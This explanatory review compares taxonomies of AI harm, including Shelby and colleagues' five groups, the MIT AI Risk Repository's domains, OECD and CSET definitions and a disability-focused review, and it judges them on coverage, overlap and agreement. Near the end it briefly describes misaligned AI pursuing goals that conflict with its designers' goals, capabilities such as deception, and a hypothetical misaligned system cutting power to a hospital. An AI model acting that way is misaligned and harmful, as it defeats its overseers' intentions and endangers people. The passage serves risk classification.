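# Taxonomies of harm from AI systems: literature reviews, incident reports and expert judgement compared

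## What a harm taxonomy is and how one is made

A taxonomy of AI harm is a set of defined categories, usually in levels, for sorting the damage that artificial intelligence systems do. Companies use taxonomies to check products before release, and the keepers of public incident collections use them to file reports of things that went wrong. Most taxonomies are recent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere keep up to date. By the end of 2025 it contained 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them from after 2020. The documents overlap a great deal but use terms differently. For example, "privacy" can refer to leaks of sensitive information from a model's training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

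### Six terms

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. The system has learned from old lending records to give lower scores to anyone with a gap in employment. As a result, many women who took time off to raise children get low scores, even though they would have repaid their loans.

A harm is damage or loss that a person, group, organisation, society or the environment suffers. Here, a creditworthy applicant is refused a loan and cannot buy a flat without it. Risk is possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity, and the bank's staff can estimate it before any customer applies. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so the faulty scoring is a hazard from the day the bank switches it on. In a near miss, harm is imminent but does not occur. This happens if a loan officer sees that the score makes no sense on the morning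 the refusal is due to go out, and approves the loan. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, as happens if nobody checks the file and the refusal is sent. Whoever records the incident needs a taxonomy that lets them classify it as lost money, unfair treatment of women, or both.

Sources differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), class near misses as hazards and keep the word "incident" for harm that has happened. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes "near harm" events. The refusal that the loan officer caught would therefore be a hazard under the OECD definition and an incident in the AIID. Definitions of harm differ too.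 Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. The bank in the example has lost a good customer, which would be a financial harm under the OECD definition but not a harm under this one, because a bank has no lived experiences.

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy strictly, as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For harms, one dimension could be whether the harm has happened, with the characteristics actual and potential, and another could be who suffers it. The characteristics within a dimension must be mutually exclusive, so that no object has two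 of them, and exhaustive, so that every object has one. The loan case is hard to fit to this definition, because the bank's scoring harms one woman and also, through the pattern of refusals, women as a group.

### Choices in the design

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides existing taxonomies into those that classify how a system failed and those that classify the harm it did. In the bank example, an engineer would want to know why the system marked the applicant down, and the applicant's lawyer would want to know what her client lost. Goals, Methods, and Failures, one of several schemes in use at the AIID, is of the first kind. It sorts incidents by what the system was for, what technology it ran on and what technical fault caused the failure. The AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research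 centre at Georgetown University, is of the second kind and sorts incidents by the damage, such as injury, financial loss or a violation of human rights.

Slattery and colleagues built one scheme of each type from the same 74 documents. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether anyone intended the outcome, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The loan refusal is classified as caused by an AI system, unintentional, and arising after deployment. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian and kills her gets the same classification. This is a weakness of sorting by cause if the purpose is to know what people suffer. Shelby and colleagues similarly complain that taxonomies of system failure help with examining how a technology can break, but much less with anticipating who or what the failure will hurt.

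It is hard to keep causes out of a classification by harm. The Domain Taxonomy in the same repository, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, is presented as a classification by effects. Its subdomains include environmental harm, but also "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers that tempts them to release unsafe systems. Competitive dynamics don't harm anyone directly but make other harms more likely. Counting cases or ranking risks across such a list therefore compares damage with the conditions that produce it.

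Designers also have to decide how much potential harm their categories should cover. CSET distinguishes four categories, from most to least certain: occurred, probable, implied and speculative. Harm is probable when a system in use has a known flaw and identifiable people are exposed to it, as with the bank's system before its first wrongful refusal. It is implied when the evidence is indirect, such as a study that finds models trained on typical lending records penalise career gaps but does not examine any bank's actual system. It is speculative when it depends on systems or conditions that do not exist. Counting potential harm lets people act before the damage occurs, but the evidence is weaker and there is no obvious limit on what to include. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

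Taxonomy makers must separately decide which possible victims to list. Perset and Aranda drew on more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments to compile a list of individuals, groups, organisations, institutions, society, property and the environment. A taxonomy that listed only individuals would include the harm to a refused applicant in the loan case but miss the harm to women as a group. A refused applicant cannot tell discrimination from bad luck, and the group harm becomes visible only when someone compares many applications.

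Anyone making a taxonomy must also decide how fine its categories should be. The OECD definition of an incident names four broad kinds of harm. The taxonomy of AIAAIC, an independent public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, has 9 top-level categories and 69 sub-categories, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists 66 types in three tiers, among them defamation and the failure of a water system. Fine categories preserve detail but take longer to apply, and they suit some people better than others. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a dispute inside a health insurer. Doctors wanted the finest possible list of procedures so that they could bill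 for each one separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted a short list that was quick to fill in. The number of categories can also depend on practical limits. The first international classification of diseases had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time.

### Where the categories come from

Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 published taxonomies from information systems, computer science and business, and found that 27 were built up from cases, 19 were derived from a theory and 24 rested on intuition. Thirty of the papers did not explain how the categories were chosen. Nickerson and colleagues propose that the designer first decide who will use the taxonomy and for what, and derive from that purpose one overriding feature that every category must follow from. The designer then alternates between cases and concepts until the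 taxonomy meets conditions fixed in advance. Designers of AI harm taxonomies have worked from three kinds of raw material.

Literature reviews start from what scholars have written. Shelby and colleagues collected 172 articles and frameworks and extracted every definition or description of harm. They clustered similar ones, named each cluster after its dominant term if it had one, and ended up with five groups. The literature offers many concepts and distinctions, but it reflects what researchers have chosen to study, and the number of papers on a harm doesn't show how often the harm happens.

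Incident schemes start from reports of single events, mostly news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM) gathers them automatically, and the AIID and AIAAIC also accept submissions from the public. An annotator then reads each report and assigns it to categories based on whatever it contains. The harms in these reports have happened to somebody, or are at least alleged to have. But somebody must also have noticed them and known that an AI system had a part in them, and the woman in the loan example may never find out.

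Expert elicitation is any structured way of collecting experts' judgements, which can cover harms that have not happened yet and that incident reports cannot describe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put 24 risks to 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. The experts gave numerical ratings with written reasons. The researchers point out that the resulting figures summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies. The 24 risks came from the literature review by Slattery and colleagues rather than from the experts, and the severity scale drew on CSET's framework for harm. Because the three methods borrow from each other, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

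### Four tests

Computer security researchers faced the same problem a generation earlier. Howard and Longstaff wanted to compare reports of break-ins on the early internet, but found that every organisation had its own terms. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), they held that the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy are mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. For taxonomies of AI harm, these criteria can be reduced to four tests: whether the categories cover the harms, whether they are distinct from each other, whether the people who apply them agree, and whether they help with a decision.

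Coverage means that every harm in the field fits somewhere in the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they collected covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. They compiled those subdomains from the same frameworks, so a harm that all 74 documents overlooked would not show up as a gap. A designer can also make a taxonomy nominally complete by adding a category named "other", in which case coverage has to be judged by how many cases end up there.

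Two categories are separate if no single harm belongs in both. One event can still cause harms in several categories. The loan refusal costs the applicant money and treats her unfairly as a woman, and an annotator who records both harms has not found a fault in the scheme. Categories overlap when the same harm fits more than one. For example, Saeri and colleagues describe the risks "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The designers of the 66-type scheme aimed for exclusive categories and checked each one by asking whether removing it would leave some harm that the scheme could no longer describe. This check shows that every category is necessary, but not whether any two overlap.

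Agreement between users is the test that most needs data from outside the design team, because a definition that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. Bowker and Star cite studies of death certificates which found that doctors have favourite categories, that these vary by region, and that autopsies often contradict the recorded cause of death. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not yet tested whether independent users can reliably place new risks in their categories. The AIID hosts several taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

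Nickerson and colleagues concede that the only sufficient condition they can offer for usefulness is circular: a taxonomy is useful if people use it. A firmer test is whether some decision would come out differently with the scheme than without it. The tests also conflict with one another. Howard and Longstaff discuss a scheme that divides attacks on computers into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Most attacks fit exactly one of the three, but knowing which one gives little insight. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of their criteria.

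### Who uses the schemes

Product teams use a taxonomy before release to think of harms they would otherwise miss. Shelby and colleagues wrote theirs for practitioners with minimal knowledge of the subject, so they kept the number of main categories small. Regulators need more precisely defined categories, because some laws require a company to report an event if it falls in a given class. Ambiguity that a product team could resolve in a ten-minute discussion can then lead to a legal dispute.

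Journalists' stories supply much of the material in the incident databases. CSET notes that in 2018 investigative journalists uncovered the Dutch tax authority's use of a risk prediction system that wrongly marked thousands of families as benefit cheats. Reporters can also check a category's earlier cases to see whether something similar has happened before. Researchers use taxonomies to compare cases across years and countries and to look for gaps in the research. Only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT repository, for example, mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

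### What categories leave in the dark

Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They regard this as inescapable and not bad in itself, but as an ethical choice that people tend to forget once the categories are in daily use. People record what a form has room for, and others plan and spend based on those records, so whatever the form leaves out is overlooked. Hospital records showed little of what nurses did before a group at the University of Iowa drew up a classification of nursing, which had 336 tasks in its original version. As one nurse put it, "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". The new categories made nurses' work visible but also easier for managers to monitor, as the designers knew.

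The bank's complaints form could do the same to the refused applicants. If it has boxes for wrong data and financial loss but none for unequal treatment, staff will close each complaint as an isolated mistake, and the records will continue to show no discrimination problem. Shelby and colleagues accept that their own kind of work carries this risk, since a taxonomy can draw action towards some issues and away from others.

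In a recent case, the Delphi study used a severity scale covering ten areas of harm, none of which directly included AI systems or animals as things that could be harmed. However, one of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. The instructions told the experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which they found difficult. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgement of how much the risk mattered. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main chart of severity.

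## The scoping review of 172 sources and its five groups of harm

Shelby and colleagues wanted to give product teams a list of harms that drew on computing research as a whole. They posted a first version in October 2022 and published the final one in 2023. Later reviewers have applied the list's five groups of harm to new fields and revised them.

### How the review worked

A scoping review maps how a field uses its terms and can include very different kinds of studies. It does not assess their quality, so it gives a definition from a careful experiment no more weight than one from an opinion piece.

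The researchers first searched the Guide to Computing Literature, a database of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for eight phrases: "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "AI harm", "ML harm" (for machine learning), "allocative harm", "representational harm", "data harm" and "harm taxonomy". They found 118 papers, or 85 after removing duplicates. They then added 125 sources by following the citations in those papers, searching the output of professional and non-governmental organisations, and drawing on their own knowledge and contacts. They kept 172 of these 210 sources and dropped 38 that did not discuss harms from algorithmic systems or that they could not get in full.

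Well over half of the 210 therefore came from citation trails, targeted searches and personal knowledge, so another team would probably have assembled a different corpus. But the wider search brought in sociology and other fields that the eight phrases might have missed. It also included the AI Incident Database, so the review is not fully independent of incident reports.

Conference papers make up 46% of the sources and journal articles 32%. The rest is "grey literature", mostly preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. About nine in ten of the conference papers appeared at ACM events, and just over two thirds of all sources date from 2020 to 2022.

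Two researchers, working separately, read each source in full and entered its definition or description of harm in a spreadsheet. They gave each new concept a code, a short label such as "physical harm", and noted each repeat. They stopped at saturation, the point at which further reading yields no new themes. This is a sensible rule, but it only shows that reading more sources of the same kind would add little. Reports from tenants' unions, for example, might still add new themes after papers from computing conferences had stopped doing so.

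They grouped the codes using reflexive thematic analysis, a method from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers who use it read the material repeatedly, label passages, gather similar labels into themes, and revise the themes as their understanding changes. "Reflexive" means that they treat their own background as part of the process and examine how it affects what they notice. On this view, researchers create themes by interpreting the texts, so two careful teams can arrive at different ones.

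Shelby and colleagues first merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". They grouped the rest by the context in which authors had mentioned them, so online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent at first went under "hate, harassment, and violence". To name each cluster, they looked at how often authors cited a term. They repeated the clustering three times and discussed their disagreements. A score for how often two coders agree would not suit this method, which does not assume that there is one right answer. Without one, though, we cannot tell from the coding whether people outside the team would apply the finished categories in the same way.

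Between April and September 2022, four of the authors also went through the taxonomy with future users from the authors' networks: product managers, software engineers who worked on fairness, policy researchers, ethicists and social scientists. These users supplied references, improved the wording, and prompted the authors to explain more clearly which harms come directly from a system and which come from people who misuse it. Some applied the draft to real or imagined projects to look for gaps. The sessions are evidence that sympathetic experts found the taxonomy usable, but a trial with people unconnected to the authors would have been stronger evidence.

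### Unfairness between social groups

The finished taxonomy has five groups, 20 sub-types and, below those, lists of specific harms. A harm at one level also counts as a harm at the level above. If a man uses an app to lock his former partner out of her house, that is technology-facilitated violence, which is a type of interpersonal harm. The authors expected policy staff to work mostly with the upper levels and engineers building model tests to need the lower ones.

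The first three groups of harm concern systems that treat some social groups worse than others. Representational harms arise when a system reproduces beliefs that place some groups above others, and they have six sub-types. Stereotyping presents an oversimplified and unwelcome picture of a group, as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Demeaning a group goes further, as when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Erasing a group means leaving it out or making it hard to see, as an image tagger would if it had a word for a church but none for a Sikh temple. Alienating happens when a system's output ignores someone's membership of a group or an injustice the group has suffered. An example would be a caption that described a photograph of a civil rights march as "people walking in a street".

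The other two sub-types both concern classification. A system denies people the opportunity to self-identify when it sorts them without their knowledge or consent, for instance by registering a non-binary person as a man. It reifies essentialist social categories when it makes a social category look like a fact of nature, for instance by inferring race or sexual orientation from a face. A camera that assigns a gender to everyone who enters a shop does both. It stops people from deciding how they are identified, and it strengthens a general belief that gender is visible in a face. An annotator could record these as two harms, but would have to think about who suffers each one.

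Allocative harms arise when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups in areas that affect well-being, such as housing, work and health care. The two sub-types are opportunity loss and economic loss. Facebook caused opportunity loss by letting advertisers exclude users by race, so some people saw fewer homes to buy or rent. Economic loss can occur when video platforms use software to decide which videos may earn advertising money. When the software penalises words that have several meanings, queer and transgender creators and creators of colour lose more income than others.

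Opportunity loss and economic loss are hard to keep apart. The first version of the taxonomy gives wrongly denied mortgages as an example of opportunity loss but lists discrimination in banking under economic loss, so an annotator could put the refused loan from the earlier example under either heading. Hiring has the same problem, since the discussion of opportunity loss covers software that ranks men's CVs above women's, while the list under economic loss includes "employment or hiring discrimination". The definition of allocative harm also excludes a man who is refused a loan because of a simple software fault unrelated to his identity, even though he is just as unable to buy his flat.

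Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others, usually because its developers had other users in mind. Speech recognition is the best-documented case. Shelby and colleagues cite research that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In a dictated message of 100 words, a Black speaker would have about 35 mistakes to correct and a white speaker about 19. The extra correcting is an example of increased labour, one of the three sub-types of quality-of-service harm.

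Another sub-type is alienation, the feeling of exclusion or annoyance that such failures cause. One user of voice technology complained that "I have to change how I speak and who I am". The remaining sub-type is service or benefit loss, where people get less out of the product or nothing at all. One person's dictated message came out meaning the opposite of what they intended and wasted a lot of somebody else's time. If a video job application is transcribed wrongly, the applicant may also miss out on the job, in which case a quality-of-service harm has led to an allocative one.

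### Harms between people and to society

Interpersonal harms arise when technology damages relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self and control. The first sub-type is loss of agency, or social control. A tenant loses agency if every landlord in town insists on the same screening software and she has no say in how it judges her. The review's own example is a photo app that showed a woman a picture of her dead mother while she was at work, which distracted her for the rest of the day. This example is less clear because it could equally be a case of diminished health and well-being, the sub-type that also covers someone whose medical app recommends the wrong dose of insulin.

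Technology-facilitated violence is the use of a system's features to harass, stalk or control someone. In one case, a woman's ex-boyfriend began to turn up wherever she went, and the air conditioning in her car switched off and would not come back on. Customer support told her that a second person was connected to the car through its app. The car's software had no fault, so a taxonomy of system failures could easily miss the case. The last harm in the group is violation of privacy. For example, a shop might work out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and send vouchers for baby clothes to her home before anyone else there knows.

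Societal harms, which Shelby and colleagues also call social system harms, damage the institutions and shared conditions that people depend on. Information harms damage people's knowledge, as when a recommendation system spreads false claims about vaccines. Cultural harms affect how a society sees a community. In one study, a participant said that an image search for "thug", which returned mostly Black men, damaged the whole Black community. Political and civic harms include the use of automated accounts to make a fringe opinion look like a majority view before an election. Macro socio-economic harms change the distribution of work and wealth, for instance when AI companies rely on poorly paid workers to label disturbing images. Environmental harms include the water that data centres consume and the electronic waste they produce.

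The five groups are defined in two different ways. The first three depend on how a system treats people because of their social group, and the last two on whether the damage falls on relations between people or on society. A single harm can fit both kinds of definition. For example, the search for "thug" is a representational harm because it stereotypes Black men, and also a cultural harm because it damages a community's standing.

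The scale of a harm can also make it hard to classify. The review lists artists who lose income to AI imitations of their work as an example of economic loss. Under macro socio-economic harms, it uses the same source to argue that image generators may undermine creative economies. One illustrator's lost commission clearly belongs under the first heading, if it belongs anywhere, and the collapse of illustration as a trade belongs under the second, but the taxonomy gives no point at which many lost commissions become a societal harm. The artists' lost income also fits poorly with the definition of allocative harm, because artists as such are not a historically marginalised group.

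### Where the names came from

The distinction between allocative and representational harm goes back to "The Problem with Bias", which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented at a 2017 conference on the history of computing. Discussions of fairness had mostly been about allocation, such as who gets a loan or a job. The term "representational harm" let researchers also object to systems that don't deny anyone such things. For example, a translation program that turns a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man doesn't deny any woman a job, but it repeats the stereotype that doctors are men, which women doctors have to live with.

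The six representational sub-types come largely from research on software that tags images. Shelby and colleagues used a 2021 version of that work. The later version, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), names only four types that image tagging can cause. Six may still suit a taxonomy that has to cover more than image tagging, but the change shows that researchers can agree on what representational harm is while still revising its subdivisions.

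Katzman and colleagues also compared their types with the ways computer scientists measure fairness in image tagging. They found five families of measurement but no one-to-one match between measurements and harms, so an engineer who knows that a system erases a group still has to work out which measurement would detect the erasure. Reducing one harm can also conflict with reducing another. For example, if a company removes all gender tags so that its software no longer labels people without asking them, a user who searches for pictures of female surgeons may find fewer.

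The same few people appear throughout this history. Barocas and Wallach helped to write both the 2017 presentation and the image-tagging paper, and Shelby and colleagues thank them for helping with the review's presentation and quality. This overlap isn't improper, and good terms often spread from a small circle, but it makes wide use of the terms weaker evidence for the distinction than if many researchers had arrived at it independently.

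### What the code counts show

Shelby and colleagues report how many codes are in each group. They found strong agreement on definitions for three of the groups and adopted the existing names. They developed the interpersonal and societal groups only while sorting the material.

| Group | Sub-types | Codes | Codes per sub-type | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 6 | 14 | 2.3 | Settled in the literature |
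| Allocative | 2 | 11 | 5.5 | Settled in the literature |
| Quality-of-service | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Settled in the literature |
| Interpersonal | 4 | 66 | 16.5 | Shaped by the authors |
| Societal | 5 | 68 | 13.6 | Shaped by the authors |

Of the 169 codes, 134 (79%) fall into the last two groups, interpersonal and societal harm. The three groups with settled names share the other 35. These counts measure the variety of concepts in each group and are a poor guide to how much attention each group gets. Each code stands for a distinct concept, and the researchers did not create a new one when a concept came up again. Fifty papers that describe stereotyping in the same way would contribute one code, while five papers that describe five forms of online abuse would contribute five.

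This reading fits the review's account quite well. Researchers who study unfair treatment of social groups share a small vocabulary, and a newcomer can learn most of it from a few heavily cited papers. The other 134 concepts come from people who study stalking, elections, mining, mental health or financial markets. These researchers have much less reason to read one another's work, and they had no common name for the harms they described until the review grouped them under two headings.

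Some of the agreement may come from the search itself. "Allocative harm" and "representational harm" were two of the researchers' eight search phrases, so they were bound to find papers that use those terms, and such papers tend to cite the same origin. None of the phrases mentioned stalking, privacy or pollution. But quality-of-service harm was not among the phrases either, and the researchers still found a settled definition of it, which suggests that the search doesn't explain all of the agreement.

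The counts also depend on how much detail each author gave. Shelby and colleagues note that some papers mention a type of harm only in passing while others describe exactly how erasure appears in one application, often because the studies have different focuses. A group could gain codes because a few authors in its area went into detail.

Researchers can also use the same name for a harm but disagree about what makes it a harm. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm do not define the term. Two researchers might both call a biased search result a representational harm, while one thinks it harms people only if they see it and the other thinks the bias is enough. A review that collects descriptions of harm will record them as agreeing.

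Because the sub-types are spread unevenly, a team that works through the list gets six prompts about how a system portrays people, an area that produced 14 codes. It gets only one prompt for environmental harm and one for privacy, even though the nine sub-types in the last two groups average almost 15 codes each. The taxonomy is therefore most detailed where researchers had already sorted the harms. A company that makes delivery robots or runs data centres would need to add its own detail.

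### Two overlaps

The authors did not aim for exclusive categories. They write that there may be grey areas within and between the groups, and they advise users to consider several dimensions of a harm together. This approach suits a product team, but counting cases requires stricter boundaries, which two parts of the taxonomy lack.

Alienation appears twice, as "alienating social groups" under representational harm and as "alienation" under quality-of-service harm. By definition, the first comes from what a system's output omits about a group, and the second from a product that fails because of who the user is. The two can overlap. If a phone assistant cannot recognise a woman's Yoruba name however often she repeats it, the product has failed her because of her identity, and she may also conclude that its makers did not think of people like her. Both definitions describe the alienation she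 feels.

The review's examples make the two groups even harder to separate. It lists "algorithmic invisibility" under alienation, a quality-of-service harm. Creators experience this when moderation software hides topics that matter to their community. But the review also lists unequal visibility as a specific harm under erasing social groups. A stricter scheme could classify such cases by whether the system portrayed people badly or worked badly for them, and record alienation separately as a possible effect of either.

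The taxonomy also puts physical injury under diminished health and well-being, within the interpersonal group, where the newcomers it was written for would probably not look. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, an annotator has to file her broken leg under harm to relations between people, although she and the passenger may never have met. Shelby and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They explain that interpersonal harm can come from the power that a technology's features give some people over others, as well as from direct contact. That explanation is reasonable for the stalker and the car app, but it stretches the word "interpersonal" a long way to cover a collision.

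Injuries can also fall under other groups. The societal group includes the use of algorithmic systems as weapons of war, so a civilian's wound from such a weapon fits both there and under health and well-being. The allocative group includes wrongly denied kidney transplants. An annotator can record both the refusal and the death that follows, but one who records only a single harm has no rule for choosing between them. The awkward placing of injury most likely results from the choice of corpus, since none of the search phrases would lead directly to research on industrial robots or vehicle safety, where injury is the main concern.

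### Limits that the authors state

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus consists mainly of English-language academic and grey literature, and that most of it reflects Western ways of seeing the world. It does include studies from India, Bangladesh and sub-Saharan Africa. But their examples of identities subject to representational harm are disability, gender, race and ethnicity, religion, and sexuality. An Indian team would want to add caste. The group definitions are general enough to include it, so this gap is easier to fix than if the taxonomy had no place for the harm.

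The focus on scholarship also left out much of what community organisations have written about the systems that affect their members. The authors tried to prioritise harms as marginalised people describe them, but mostly had to rely on researchers to report those descriptions. A campaigner against tenant-screening software may speak of insult or exhaustion where a researcher writes of opportunity loss, and the taxonomy uses the researcher's term. The authors call for a survey of community organisations' writing and say that some harms may not yet have a name in the literature.

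Source collection ended in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review found little research on actual harm from image and code generators. Its sources could hardly cover what happens when large numbers of people confide in chatbots every day, or when AI agents act on websites without supervision. Some of this fits the review's sub-types, such as diminished well-being, but nobody had tested whether the sub-types describe it well.

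The authors wrote the taxonomy so that teams would depend less on what their members already know, but they also worry that it may have the opposite effect if teams stop looking for harms beyond the list. They ask users to keep reflecting critically, which is good advice but easy to skip under a deadline. Researchers could test this worry by giving the same product to two sets of teams, only one of which has the list, and comparing how many harms outside the list each set identifies.

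The review also warns against treating the taxonomy as complete or relying on it alone to measure how harmful a system is. A system that causes ten sub-types of harm is not necessarily worse than one that causes two, since one of the two may involve a death. Some drawbacks of technology, such as the difficulty of having personal data deleted or moved to another service, may not count as harms.

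## Later literature reviews and what they corrected

The five groups came from research on many kinds of people and software. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) applied them to disabled people only.

### Disabled people as a test case

The three researchers searched the ACM's digital library for papers from 2019 to 2023 that mentioned disability, some form of AI, and harm or bias. They chose venues that deal with AI ethics, accessibility or people's everyday use of computers, because they wanted to centre disabled people's own experience. Adding a few sources from elsewhere gave them 423 publications, and they discarded 347. Of those discarded, 150 mentioned disability only in passing and another 160 contained little about harm. Seventy-two of the remaining 76 came from ACM venues, which had also supplied most of the conference papers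 in the original review.

The first author read the 76 papers for accounts, by disabled participants or by researchers, of a system affecting disabled people's well-being. The author first gave each account every label from the taxonomy that seemed to fit, then on a second pass either picked one root harm or split the account into separate harms. For example, the author counted a chatbot that described disabled people in clichés and left out non-physical disabilities once as stereotyping and once as erasure. This gave 175 instances of harm, which the author grouped into 48 patterns.

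Quality-of-service harm was especially common. The largest sub-type was service or benefit loss, with 28 instances in 17 papers, though part of its lead may come from Wang and colleagues merging increased labour into it. One wheelchair user reported that face recognition on a Windows computer recognised the user's cat but not the user, who usually had to get down on the floor to log in. The largest of the five groups, however, was interpersonal harm, with 61 instances.

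Research with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers also shows a weakness in the usual evidence for quality-of-service harm. Punctuation errors in captions hinder these viewers more than misspelt words do, but the word error rate, the measure used in the comparison of Black and white speakers, does not reflect this. Captioning software can therefore have a low word error rate even when its captions are hard for these viewers to follow.

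Wang and colleagues added three patterns that the original taxonomy lacked. Blind people often cannot check whether an app has described a photograph correctly, so they have to depend on it. Organisations may rush to meet a legal duty with cheap assistive technology, such as automatic sign-language translation in place of human interpreters, and Deaf people then lose a service that worked. Software that treats disability as a defect to detect or cure reinforces the "medical model", which many disability scholars reject because it ignores how a person's surroundings create the difficulty. The researchers class blind users' dependence on the app as a quality-of-service harm in their introduction, but list it under interpersonal harm in their results.

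The researchers found no direct example of environmental harm. The choice of papers probably explains this, since people asked about their phone apps are unlikely to mention a data centre's water supply. The researchers still expect disabled people to bear a disproportionate share of the climate harm from AI.

All the other sub-types had at least one instance, so the taxonomy is broad enough for a population with its own needs. This result is modest because the annotator started from the existing categories and looked for harms that fit them, which makes empty categories unlikely. The researchers also chose not to seek agreement on the labels, because they valued conflicting readings. A second reader might find different harms in the same 76 papers, or group the same harms differently.

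### A review of other people's frameworks

Slattery and colleagues reviewed frameworks instead of studies. Their search produced 17,288 records, which two reviewers screened using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most likely candidates first. Forty-three documents qualified, and recommendations from experts and the public added 31 more by the end of 2025. The reviewers excluded documents about only one sector or kind of risk, so a paper like the disability review would probably not have qualified.

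The database contains 1,725 "risks" copied from 74 documents. Each is a category or sub-category from one of those documents, so the same danger can be counted more than once. If ten documents list leaks of personal data, the database has at least ten entries for such leaks.

The team sorted the entries by applying the most suitable existing scheme and changing it where entries did not fit. For the Domain Taxonomy, they started with the six areas in a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. The entries left over mostly concerned unsafe or unreliable systems, security weaknesses, and failures of competition and governance, so the team added a seventh domain and widened others. They could then place 1,506 of the entries. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now uses the same domains for reports of real events.

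The scoping review by Shelby and colleagues is one of the 74 documents. The last column of the table shows how many subdomains the team found in the review.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that mention the domain | Found in the scoping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 2 of 3 |
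| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 67% | 1 of 2 |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 47% | 1 of 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 73% | 2 of 3 |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 52% | 2 of 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% | 2 of 6 |
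| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals in conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 78% | 0 of 6 |

The total of 10 out of 24 subdomains is probably too low. The scoping review covers artists' lost income and weapons of war, but the team did not count it as covering "devaluation of human effort" or "cyberattacks and weapons". One person coded each entry and chose the single most relevant subdomain, so a broad entry such as "macro socio-economic harms" could count toward only one.

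The zero in the last row reflects a real gap. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, for instance because its training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or breaking into computers, that could cause mass harm if a criminal used them, if the system were misaligned, or if it malfunctioned. Multi-agent risks arise when systems that are safe alone interact. In one experiment, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear it.

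Most of these are sources of harm, like competitive dynamics in the sixth domain. If a misaligned system cut the power to a hospital, the patients' deaths would still fit under diminished health and well-being in the five groups. But nothing in the five groups would prompt a team working through them to ask whether its system could do something like this.

The wider scheme is also coarser. It puts a refused loan and an insulting caption together under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", whereas the scoping review puts them in separate groups with eight sub-types in total. It also has no subdomain for physical injury. A pedestrian's death under a self-driving car would most likely count as a lack of robustness, so nobody could use the domains to count how many people AI systems had injured.

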